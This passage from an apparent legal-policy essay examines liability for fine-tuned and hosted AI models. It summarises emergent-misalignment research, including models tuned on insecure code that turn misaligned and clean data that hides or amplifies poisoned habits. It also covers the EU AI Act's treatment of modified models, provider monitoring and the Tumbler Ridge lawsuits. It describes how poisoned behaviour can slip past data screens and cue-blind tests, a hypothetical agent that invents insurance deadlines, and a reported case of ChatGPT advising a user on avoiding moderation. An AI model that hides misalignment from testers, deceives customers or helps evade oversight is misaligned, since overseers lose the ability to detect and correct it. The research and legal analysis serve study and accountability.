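The Oakfield agent learned something that was in the file, but tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects the file never mentions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About a fifth of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

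*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) notes that matched comparison models did not show the effect. One of them was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a security class. So how the code changed the model depended on the conversation around it.

Several groups have since repeated or extended the experiment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code worsened its results on all six tests, by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 13.4 on general alignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell in all four models that the researchers tuned on insecure code. They tuned two of these, both GPT models, through OpenAI's own service, so the training that lowered the scores ran on the provider's computers.

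Bad financial advice, which is closer to a roofing pitch than insecure code is, can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

Not every model reacts like this. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, earlier researchers found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model. The rates are also hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they depend on the judge and the scoring thresholds, that general damage from tuning can look like misalignment, and that two models with the same rate may misbehave in different ways. For the homeowners, the kind of misbehaviour matters more than the rate. A sales agent that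 praised dictators in 5% of its test answers would probably never discuss them with a homeowner, but one that invented facts at the same rate would do damage every day.

The researchers also chose most of these training files because they were bad. The experiments don't show how often an ordinary business's file has such effects, and it would be a mistake to assume that it often does.

### When clean examples make things worse

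*Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, shows that mixing harmless examples into a suspect file, like other common fixes, can hide misalignment instead of removing it. The tuned models behaved well on ordinary questions but became misaligned again when a question resembled the training material. With GPT-4o, putting the question in a coding template was enough to cause this.

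In those experiments the bad examples did harm by themselves, and the clean ones narrowed it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which bad examples had almost no effect until clean ones were added. The researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up habits from the output of an identical copy even when the output doesn't show them. A fresh copy tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

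In a second experiment, on misalignment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Each training set had 970 examples.

| Training | Misaligned answers under the cheating prompt | Under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples only | 6.7% | Not much different from the untuned model |
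| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The untuned model's rate under the cheating prompt was 4.3%. Someone who tested the second model only under an ordinary prompt would have noticed almost nothing.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of writing numbers, so the training can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly credits the task. The clean lists have the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their model, the share of the habit that the copy picks up is

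L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly the training resists crediting the task and the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

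The language experiments used two small models and data the researchers had built for the purpose. The kind of clean data also mattered. When maths problems replaced the clean examples in the cheating experiment, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with poisoned examples alone. But the results still show that a tuned model isn't safe just because its training data passed a screen.

They also complicate the provider's role. A provider that adds well-behaved sales calls to the roofing firm's file as a precaution might strengthen a bad habit, because those calls would closely match the firm's own. General chat examples seem less risky. The training settings matter too. In the German experiment with the second model, Gemma, the habit disappeared when the researchers used a simpler optimiser, the software that calculates how to adjust the weights. Customers of a hosted service can rarely choose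 the optimiser.

### What each party could foresee

In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether someone in the defendant's position should have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen.

The manager could see the risk in the Oakfield transcripts without doing research because he knew the salesman had used a list and the agent had none. A provider that offered only self-service tuning would know neither fact, but it could still foresee that customers would upload conversations in which employees relied on information the model wouldn't have, and warn about this in its instructions.

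A provider should know about the risk of emergent misalignment, even if its customer doesn't. Suppose that after training on pushy sales calls, the agent starts telling homeowners to inspect wet roofs by themselves, which the salesman never did. The manager can fairly say he was teaching it to sell. Nobody expects a roofer to follow AI research, but a company that sells fine-tuning has had good reason since 2025 to know that training on a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. It may not know which datasets will do this, because the results vary so much between models and datasets. That is a decent reason not to blame it for accepting the job, but it can still be expected to test the fine-tuned model or tell the customer to.

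The findings on diluted poison date from November 2026, so it would be unfair to hold them against anyone who tuned a model earlier. A court might also doubt that an effect in small research models makes harm from a large commercial one foreseeable. Still, the findings make it harder for a provider that screens a customer's data one batch at a time to argue that nobody had reason to expect trouble from the batches combined.

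Providers can reply that nobody knows how to predict these changes. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) agree in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They know of no technique for predicting how much a given amount of tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will come soon. The model therefore has to be tested after it is tuned.

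Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose that the provider test the original model on standard benchmarks and the customer test the tuned version in the setting where it will work. If somebody keeps a copy of the original, experts can later run both versions to find out whether the tuning caused the harm. This is sensible, but the provider's general tests cover only the model before tuning, and the customer's tests cover only roofing calls. Nobody checks the tuned model's general behaviour, which is where emergent misalignment occurs. A provider that hosts the tuned version could repeat its standard tests on it at fairly little expense.

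Even a careful test can miss behaviour that depends on a cue. Suppose the agent mentions lapsed insurance in 30% of its calls to Oakfield and never elsewhere. If 20 of 1,000 test calls go to Oakfield, the testers will see about six bad calls and may attribute them to chance. The manager could tell them to focus on Oakfield, but he might not think of it.

### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals directly with people who change someone else's AI. It gives most duties to the "provider", a term it uses broadly enough that a customer can become one too.

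Under Article 25, this happens with high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in three ways:

- The customer puts its own name or trade mark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system. This means making a change that the original safety assessment didn't plan for, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
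- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

A German roofing firm's sales agent wouldn't normally be high-risk, so Article 25 wouldn't apply however the firm tuned it. It would apply if the firm used a general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks its job applicants. Schnurr (2026) gives nearly this example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* and stresses that the new purpose triggers the duties, not any technical change. Tuning is harder to classify. Schnurr describes an employer that buys a recruiting system and regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications. This retraining may change how the system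 treats different groups. Whether it is a substantial modification depends partly on what the vendor anticipated in its original assessment. The vendor can therefore influence who later has to reassess the system by how broadly it writes that assessment.

Scholars also disagree about how easily a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg think this happens as soon as a company's personnel department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates, even if a person checks the result. Schnurr is less sure that it happens when employees use a general assistant to summarise or compare CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Neither question is urgent, because EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

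### The one-third guideline

Article 25 covers systems, and the Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission (2025) tried to settle this in guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only the modification.

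A common estimate of training compute is six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of one. For a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Threshold: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴
- Tuning on 100 million tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹

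The tuning job is 50,000 times too small to reach the threshold, which would require a customer to train on 5 trillion tokens. The roofing firm's 2,000 transcripts, at 500 tokens each, total a million tokens, so a single pass through them is 5 million times too small.

If the customer can't find out or estimate the original compute, a fixed threshold applies instead. For a model of this size, it would be a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². That is 63 times lower, so the test is stricter for a customer that knows less about the model, but the 100-million-token job would still be about 800 times too small to reach it.

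Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. The Llama model whose misaligned answers rose to 40.7% also had 70 billion parameters, and no ordinary research dataset of financial advice comes close to 5 trillion tokens. The European Commission chose compute largely because companies can estimate it easily, and it admits that few modifications may currently qualify. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let developers build on existing models without excessive burdens. That aim is reasonable for rules about paperwork, since a small firm shouldn't have to write a copyright policy just because it tuned a model on its own phone calls.

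One of the Commission's reasons is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the model's systemic risk. That may be true, but it is less convincing as a reason because the experiments suggest that the provider often can't foresee the effects of much smaller modifications either.

The guidelines cover only the AI Act, and they aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Neither a homeowner who lost money nor the provider could rely on the threshold to prove whether anyone was liable.

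### When the provider runs the tuning

The guideline covers when a customer takes on duties of its own. It says little about a provider that does the training on its own machines. A footnote says that regulators must decide case by case whether the original provider or somebody else modified the model, and that an important factor may be who controls the weights, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API".

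In hosted tuning, the provider controls the weights. If that makes the provider the modifier, the threshold is irrelevant, because the Commission treats any later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider would have to keep the model's documentation up to date and, for the most capable models, keep assessing the risks. If the customer is the modifier, its tuning job is far too small to give it any duties, and the guidelines don't specify who is responsible for the change.

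According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), they seem to imply that the original provider stays responsible for changes below the threshold, even if somebody else made those changes. On either reading, a provider that hosts the tuning probably keeps its duties. But it has to infer this from a footnote and an omission, neither of which covers what to do about 10,000 private versions of one model, when the provider could hardly write new documentation for each.

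Orrick advises providers to protect themselves by contract. A provider can limit the kinds of tuning a customer does and require the customer to report modifications, allow audits and pay any resulting fines. These terms would help with regulators, but in a lawsuit over the Oakfield calls, the homeowners could use the reports and audits to show what the provider knew.

Managed tuning fits the guidelines even less well. Training "performed by the provider" counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, which suggests that the provider keeps its duties. But under another passage, a company that has a general-purpose model developed on its behalf and markets it is the provider. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* likewise concluded from the draft that a developer working for such a customer isn't the provider. If the roofing firm paid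 the provider's staff to build a tuned model and then sold it to other roofers under its own name, each company could cite a passage to argue that the other was the provider, however much compute the tuning used.

### Other tests for modified models

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a second test. A modifier would also become a provider if a structured assessment of the likely consequences showed that the change creates major risks. Tuning on a source full of hate speech would qualify, even if the file were small. So would tuning on news reports that lead a model to accuse real people of crimes.

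This approach is better than counting operations, but it works only if somebody recognises the risk. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to rely on compute, yet they say that well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns. A file of genuine, polite calls from a successful roofing business looks like that kind of data, so any risk in training on it could be missed.

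Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure the change in behaviour directly. The first compares the models' capabilities in four broad areas and adds up the differences. If the original scores 4, 4, 3 and 5, and the tuned version scores 4, 3, 3 and 5, the distance is 1. The second compares the models' answers to individual questions, on a scale where 1 means the answers always match and 0 means they match no more often than those of two unrelated models. The researchers prefer the first for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a new one, because it captures broad changes.

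The second measure looks more useful for deciding who is responsible for harm. The Oakfield agent is as capable as the original, so its distance on the first measure could be 0. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's inclinations can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring inclinations to later research. Comparing individual answers could catch the false claim if the questions covered Oakfield.

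Other proposals assign responsibility partly by how much control each party has. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects that the law treats tuning as ordinary use of a model, even though it changes what the model can do and what risks it carries. Zhang would base liability on the ability to control those changes, impose a duty of care throughout the tuning, and require companies to disclose risks and keep records. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and treats the "fine-tuner" as a separate role between the model's maker and the business that uses it.

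Both approaches are closer to the question a court would face, but they are easiest to apply when one company does the tuning. In a hosted job, the customer chooses the examples and the provider runs the training. Each performs part of the fine-tuner's role, so control has to be assessed step by step. For the Oakfield calls, the most important steps were choosing the transcripts and testing the agent. In self-service tuning, the manager chose the transcripts and had the better chance of testing the agent properly. If the agent had instead become careless about safety in general, the provider would have been much better placed to notice.

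In managed tuning, the provider's staff may have both chosen the training data and tuned the model. An engineer who picked the Oakfield calls because they led to so many bookings helped decide what the agent says, and so can hardly blame the customer's data. Picking the calls would probably also count as substantial participation under American product liability law.

### Giving up control of the weights

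A provider that publishes its weights can't screen the roofing firm's file, test the tuned model or switch it off. Teichmann thinks it is right that the AI Act relaxes some duties in this case, since the provider no longer has the control that justified them. Orrick's reading of the one-third guideline would produce an odd result here, because the original provider would remain responsible for changes it can't discover.

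A company that hosts tuning could complain that this rewards its competitors for having fewer safeguards. The complaint has some merit, because a provider that publishes its weights chooses to do so, knowing that people will tune the model. That provider should still answer for defects that were already in the model and for failing to mention dangers it knew about. But tuning on the Oakfield transcripts would have produced the same agent without the provider doing anything for this customer, so it is hard to describe the tuning as something the provider and customer did together.

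Hosting also gives the provider control over updates. When it retires the original model, the firm's tuned version usually goes too, and somebody has to train the replacement on the old file. Training on the same insecure code that badly affected GPT-4o had no such effect on Qwen3-32B, so a file that was harmless with one model may not be harmless with the next. If the provider moves the firm to a new model and retrains it automatically, the firm's earlier tests are little evidence of how the new agent will behave on its next call. The manager hasn't changed anything, so he has no reason to test again unless the provider tells him about the switch.

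## Monitoring what customers do

A provider that hosts a customer's model can usually look at the traffic, and the large providers scan at least some of it for breaches of their rules. If the roofing firm's agent starts inventing insurance deadlines after an update, the provider may find out before the manager does. Monitoring can lead to three things, with different legal effects:

- Knowledge: the provider learns that the agent is telling homeowners something false.
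- Power to intervene: it can block the calls, warn the firm or close the account.
- A duty to intervene: the law requires it to act, and an injured homeowner can sue if it doesn't.

A provider can switch off any account it hosts, including one it has never looked at, so it can have the power to stop a customer without knowing what the customer is doing. Even a provider with both the power and the knowledge can have no legal duty to intervene. American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's wrongdoing, even when that would be easy, and the Supreme Court relied on this principle in Taamneh. A duty needs another basis, such as a promise to keep watch or a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. A provider whose own model tells the lie isn't quite a bystander, but that is an argument about negligence or a defective product, and homeowners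 can make it whether or not the provider monitors its customers.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

The fear that checking content creates liability goes back to two New York cases from the early days of online services. CompuServe gave subscribers access to a journalism forum that an outside company ran. The forum carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcasting, and the owners of a competing newsletter sued CompuServe over statements about them in Rumorville. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal judge compared CompuServe to a library or a bookshop, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know about it. CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before its subscribers could, so it won without a trial.

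The online service Prodigy marketed itself to families. It published rules for its message boards, ran software that screened out offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. Subscribers posted about 60,000 messages a day, far more than Prodigy could check by hand. In 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its finance board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed fraud. In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995), a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy's control over its boards made it a publisher, as responsible for the message as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. The parties later settled.

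Together, the rulings made it safest for a service to check nothing. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to overturn the Prodigy decision. Besides giving services immunity for other people's content, Section 230 protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers objectionable. If the provider blocked the roofing agent's calls as deceptive and the firm sued over lost bookings, the provider could try to use this second protection. It may be available even to a company that has lost the immunity, because the Ninth Circuit said in Barnes v. Yahoo (2009) that a service can rely on it even if the service helped to develop the content.

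But this protection covers only blocking, so it doesn't help a provider that noticed the false deadlines and left the agent running. The main immunity doesn't help either if the model's words count as the provider's own content. An AI provider could therefore face a version of the problem that Congress solved for message boards.

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses the same problem. Under Article 7, a conduit or host doesn't lose its exemption from liability solely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith, but what a host finds still counts as actual knowledge. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor. Article 18 requires a host to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is uncertain how far these articles apply to text that a model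 composes.

### Promising to keep watch

American law has a rule for people who take on a safety task and do it badly. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, someone who performs a service for another, and should recognise that a third person's safety depends on it, can be liable to that third person for physical harm caused by carelessness. At least one of three further conditions must hold:

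- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The helper had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third person.
- The client or the third person relied on the service.

Safety inspections are a typical example. In Nelson v. Union Wire Rope (1964), an insurer had inspected a client's building site, and a hoist there later fell with workers on it. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the insurer could be liable to the workers.

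Suppose the provider sells the roofing firm a "monitored" plan and promises to check calls for unsafe advice, so the manager stops listening to recordings. The scanner breaks down for a week without anyone noticing. That week, the agent tells a homeowner to photograph his roof before six o'clock, and he climbs up and falls. The manager's reliance on the promise would probably satisfy the third condition, because he might otherwise have kept listening and caught the problem.

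Like product liability, the rule doesn't help homeowners who lost only money. It also applies only if the promise covers the danger that caused the harm. Dow Chemical had researched the toxicity of silicones for Dow Corning, which later made breast implants. In Artiglio v. Corning (1998), the California Supreme Court held that this research didn't make Dow Chemical responsible for the safety of the implants. Similarly, a provider that promises to scan for spam hasn't promised to catch dangerous advice about roofs.

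Careless work also doesn't increase a risk just because careful work would have reduced it. In Paz v. State of California (2000), the same court rejected a claim against companies that had been slow to install traffic lights at a junction, because the companies had left the junction no more dangerous than before. A provider that monitors customers' use of its model for its own purposes, but does so badly, could make the same argument. It could add that it was protecting its own business and had not undertaken a service for anyone else.

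Section 230 can block such a claim as well. In Barnes, a man posted fake Yahoo profiles of his former girlfriend, Cecilia Barnes, with nude photographs. After Barnes complained several times, a Yahoo employee said she would personally take the matter to the people who could stop it, but the profiles stayed up for about two more months. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had been careless in carrying out its undertaking, because removing posts is something publishers do, but it let her argue that Yahoo had broken a promise to her. For a service that still has Section 230 immunity, a specific assurance to a victim may therefore create more legal risk than careless monitoring.

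### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. According to one complaint, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself.

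The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old with a catastrophic brain injury, sued OpenAI first, in British Columbia. They alleged that the company had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was planning a mass casualty event (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Seven suits followed in the federal court in San Francisco in April, and 30 more in September. The province sued on 21 September and claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

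The families in the April suits say OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the account and aided and abetted the shooter. They also say that GPT-4o, the model she used, was a defective product because it accepted and elaborated on violent thoughts instead of challenging them (NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026)). The claim about reporting depends largely on whether anyone at OpenAI read her conversations, but the defect claim doesn't.

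OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". An apology isn't an admission that the law required a report. The September complaints allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. OpenAI denies this, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that political and public relations considerations played no part. The dispute affects how bad the decision looks, but the plaintiffs may not need to win it. If OpenAI's specialists concluded that the threat was credible, the company would have trouble denying that it knew of the danger, whoever made the final decision.

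OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a separate motion, whose unredacted text became public on 7 December 2026, it denied having any duty to report her. It said it doesn't have the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

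That duty comes from Tarasoff v. Regents (1976). A patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained the patient, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the victim. Four years later, in Thompson v. County of Alameda, the court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood without saying which one.

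OpenAI's argument is fairly strong under this law. OpenAI isn't a therapist, and an unspecified threat of gun violence looks more like *Thompson* than *Tarasoff*. The families can answer that they wanted OpenAI to call the police, which is much easier than finding and warning every possible victim. But the plaintiffs in *Thompson* also complained that the county hadn't told the local police, and they lost. The families would do better to stress that OpenAI, unlike the county, was supplying the shooter with a product that responded to her plans.

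OpenAI also disputes how the plaintiffs describe those responses. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that her use fell by over 90% after she complained about the new version in autumn 2025. If accurate, these figures weaken the claim that the model never challenged her, but they don't rule out harmful answers among its other responses. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). It is also unclear why so many refusals didn't lead to a second review, though refusals are automatic and don't show that any employee saw the requests.

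No court has yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything. In the main ruling so far, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs quoted in the complaints entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. She found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act restricts when communications services may disclose what their users write. Even where it applies, it allows but does not require a company to tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death.

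OpenAI is using a similar defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denies it could have known what the gunman planned. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI staff discussed the account eight months before the attack.

### When a business stands in between

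Van Rootselaar used a consumer account, so OpenAI had her conversations, could ban her without affecting anyone else, and had no intermediary to alert. Each of these is different when the customer is a business.

Suppose a homeowner tells the roofing agent that he will shoot the next roofer who comes to his door, and the provider's scan flags the call. The provider may have only a recording and a phone number, while the firm knows his name and address and has a roofer due there on Thursday. The obvious first step is to alert the firm, which can cancel the visit and call the police. Closing the firm's account would not protect the roofer. If the customer were a hospital, closing its account could also deprive other patients of a service because one patient made a threat.

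Alerting the customer doesn't help if the customer is the source of the danger. If the manager wants the agent to lie, a warning may only lead him to hide the lie better. The provider then has to act on its own, usually by suspending the service. It knows more precisely whom to suspend than OpenAI did after Van Rootselaar opened a second account.

The undertaking rule also fits a business deployment better. OpenAI can say it scanned ChatGPT for its own purposes, but a provider that charges a customer for safety monitoring is performing a service for someone else. The contract will specify what the provider promised to look for. It may also prevent the provider from looking, because some business customers insist that the provider keep no record of their traffic. A customer that insisted on this should find it hard to complain that the provider missed a problem, but the people the customer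 injures never agreed to the restriction.

### What a flag tells the provider

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, and in 10 of them someone is planning real violence. Its detector catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, even this excellent detector would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations a day along with about 10 dangerous ones.

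| | Conversations | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | About 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | About 10,000 |

A flag therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of being right. Most false alarms would come from novelists, gamers, students of history and people who are angry but harmless. A provider that has only the flag doesn't know that a user is dangerous, and it isn't wilfully blind either. If it passed every flag to the police, they would get 10,000 useless reports a day.

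Human review raises the chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous. At five minutes for each flag, reading them all would take about 834 hours, or an eight-hour day for roughly 104 people. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept every true one, about 100 harmless conversations and 10 dangerous ones would remain. The chance that a given case is real would have risen from one in a thousand to one in 11. Some cases would be much clearer than others, since the name of a school, a date and a list of weapons would give a reviewer far stronger evidence than that average. The allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat is therefore more important than the automatic flag.

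The Bouck ruling on automated review concerned advertisements that were obviously absurd. It would be unfair to apply the same reasoning to a provider whose detector had flagged one violent story among 10,000.

Monitoring a business can be more informative than monitoring a consumer, because many flags come from one source. If the roofing agent makes 3,000 honest calls, a detector for deceptive selling with the same error rate should flag about three. If the agent invents a deadline in one call out of 25, the detector will flag about 122. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The detector might be misreading ordinary roofing talk, but an employee could check by listening to ten flagged calls, which would probably take less than an hour. Refusing to listen to any of them would be much closer to wilful blindness than overlooking a single flag from a consumer.

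### When listening is the violation

Listening to the calls could break the law. The California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids outsiders from listening in on a phone call without the consent of everyone on it, and the people on the call can claim $5,000 for each violation. A company's own staff aren't outsiders on its calls, but it's harder to determine whether an AI vendor counts as part of the business that hired it.

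In Ambriz v. Google, people who had phoned companies such as Home Depot and Verizon sued Google over its call-centre software. The software can talk to callers itself, or transcribe a call as it happens and suggest replies to a human employee. The law firm Goodwin describes two tests that federal courts in California have used to decide whether a vendor is a third party. Under the extension test, a vendor that doesn't receive the data for itself is an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder on the customer's desk. Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it could use the data for its own benefit, even if it never does.

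Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing Mobley's case against Workday, applied the capability test in February 2025 and refused to dismiss the claim. Google had argued that it couldn't train its models on the calls without its customers' permission and that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that it had trained on them. Lin thought the allegation that Google could train on the calls was enough at that stage. The plaintiffs later amended their complaint, and in June 2026 Google again asked her to dismiss it, arguing that the businesses had told callers about the recording and the outside service providers, as Google requires (MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026)).

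The capability test seems too broad if it is based only on what is technically possible, because nearly any company that processes calls on its own computers could find some use for them. The test makes more sense if a company under an enforceable ban on such use counts as lacking the capability. The requirement that Google get its customer's permission is a weaker safeguard than a ban, because the customer might give permission without its callers noticing.

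If the roofing firm were in California and nobody told the homeowners that an outside company was receiving their words, 3,000 calls could cost $15 million, ten times the basic damages under the TCPA. The agent can't answer unless the provider processes what homeowners say, so the dispute would be about what else the provider could do with the recordings. Keeping them to improve its models would clearly benefit the provider. Scanning them for fraud is harder to classify because it protects both the homeowners and the provider's reputation. The provider could reduce the risk by having the agent tell people at the start of each call who is listening and why, and by using the recordings only for that purpose.

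### Whether liability teaches providers to look away

The Prodigy problem suggests a general argument against holding providers liable for what monitoring reveals:

1. A provider that monitors its customers learns about misuse it wouldn't otherwise discover.
2. Knowing about misuse makes it more likely to lose a lawsuit.
3. Providers take this into account when they decide how much to monitor.
4. A provider that doesn't monitor faces no comparable risk.
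5. So this kind of liability leads to less monitoring and more harm.

The first premise is true of misuse that nobody reports, but victims often complain. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a woman alleges that she reported a user to OpenAI, and that the company called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing about his account. He was later arrested on charges including communicating bomb threats. A provider that turned off its scanner would still receive such complaints, and ignoring them would look much worse than not scanning.

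How much a provider's knowledge hurts its case depends on the claim. A plaintiff must prove knowledge for aiding and abetting, but not for a claim over a defective agent. Monitoring also produces evidence that a provider can use in its defence. OpenAI, for example, can cite 1,800 refusals only because it has records of them.

The third premise is plausible, but there is little evidence of how strong the effect is. Providers also monitor to catch stolen credit cards, stop competitors from copying their models and avoid scandals. Prodigy moderated its boards to attract families, and the law was only one of its considerations. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise a provider to scan for fewer kinds of misuse or to have its investigators put less in writing. Either change could weaken monitoring even if the provider kept its scanner.

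The fourth premise depends on what the law requires of those who don't monitor. It is mostly right in the United States now, because never building a scanner doesn't count as wilful blindness. Lawmakers could change this by requiring some monitoring or reporting. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that mandatory reporting laws are needed. In the same report, Goldman worries that overly strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them, and he sees these cases as really about free speech.

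The 10,000 false alarms support Goldman's concern if a provider must report every flag. A duty to report only what a reviewer judges to be a credible threat would produce far fewer mistakes. But if providers could choose how many reviewers to employ, they could avoid the duty by employing fewer. That would recreate the look-away problem at the review stage, so the law would also have to set some minimum for review.

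The argument is therefore persuasive against treating every flag as knowledge, but much weaker against holding a company liable for ignoring a threat that its employees have already read and judged credible. A company could avoid that liability only by giving up human review or by not letting reviewers reach conclusions, and regulators and business customers who pay for monitoring would be able to see either choice.

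### A deployment the provider can't see

Sometimes a provider cannot see a deployment even if it wants to. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, a Palantir system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

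Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude played in this one (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

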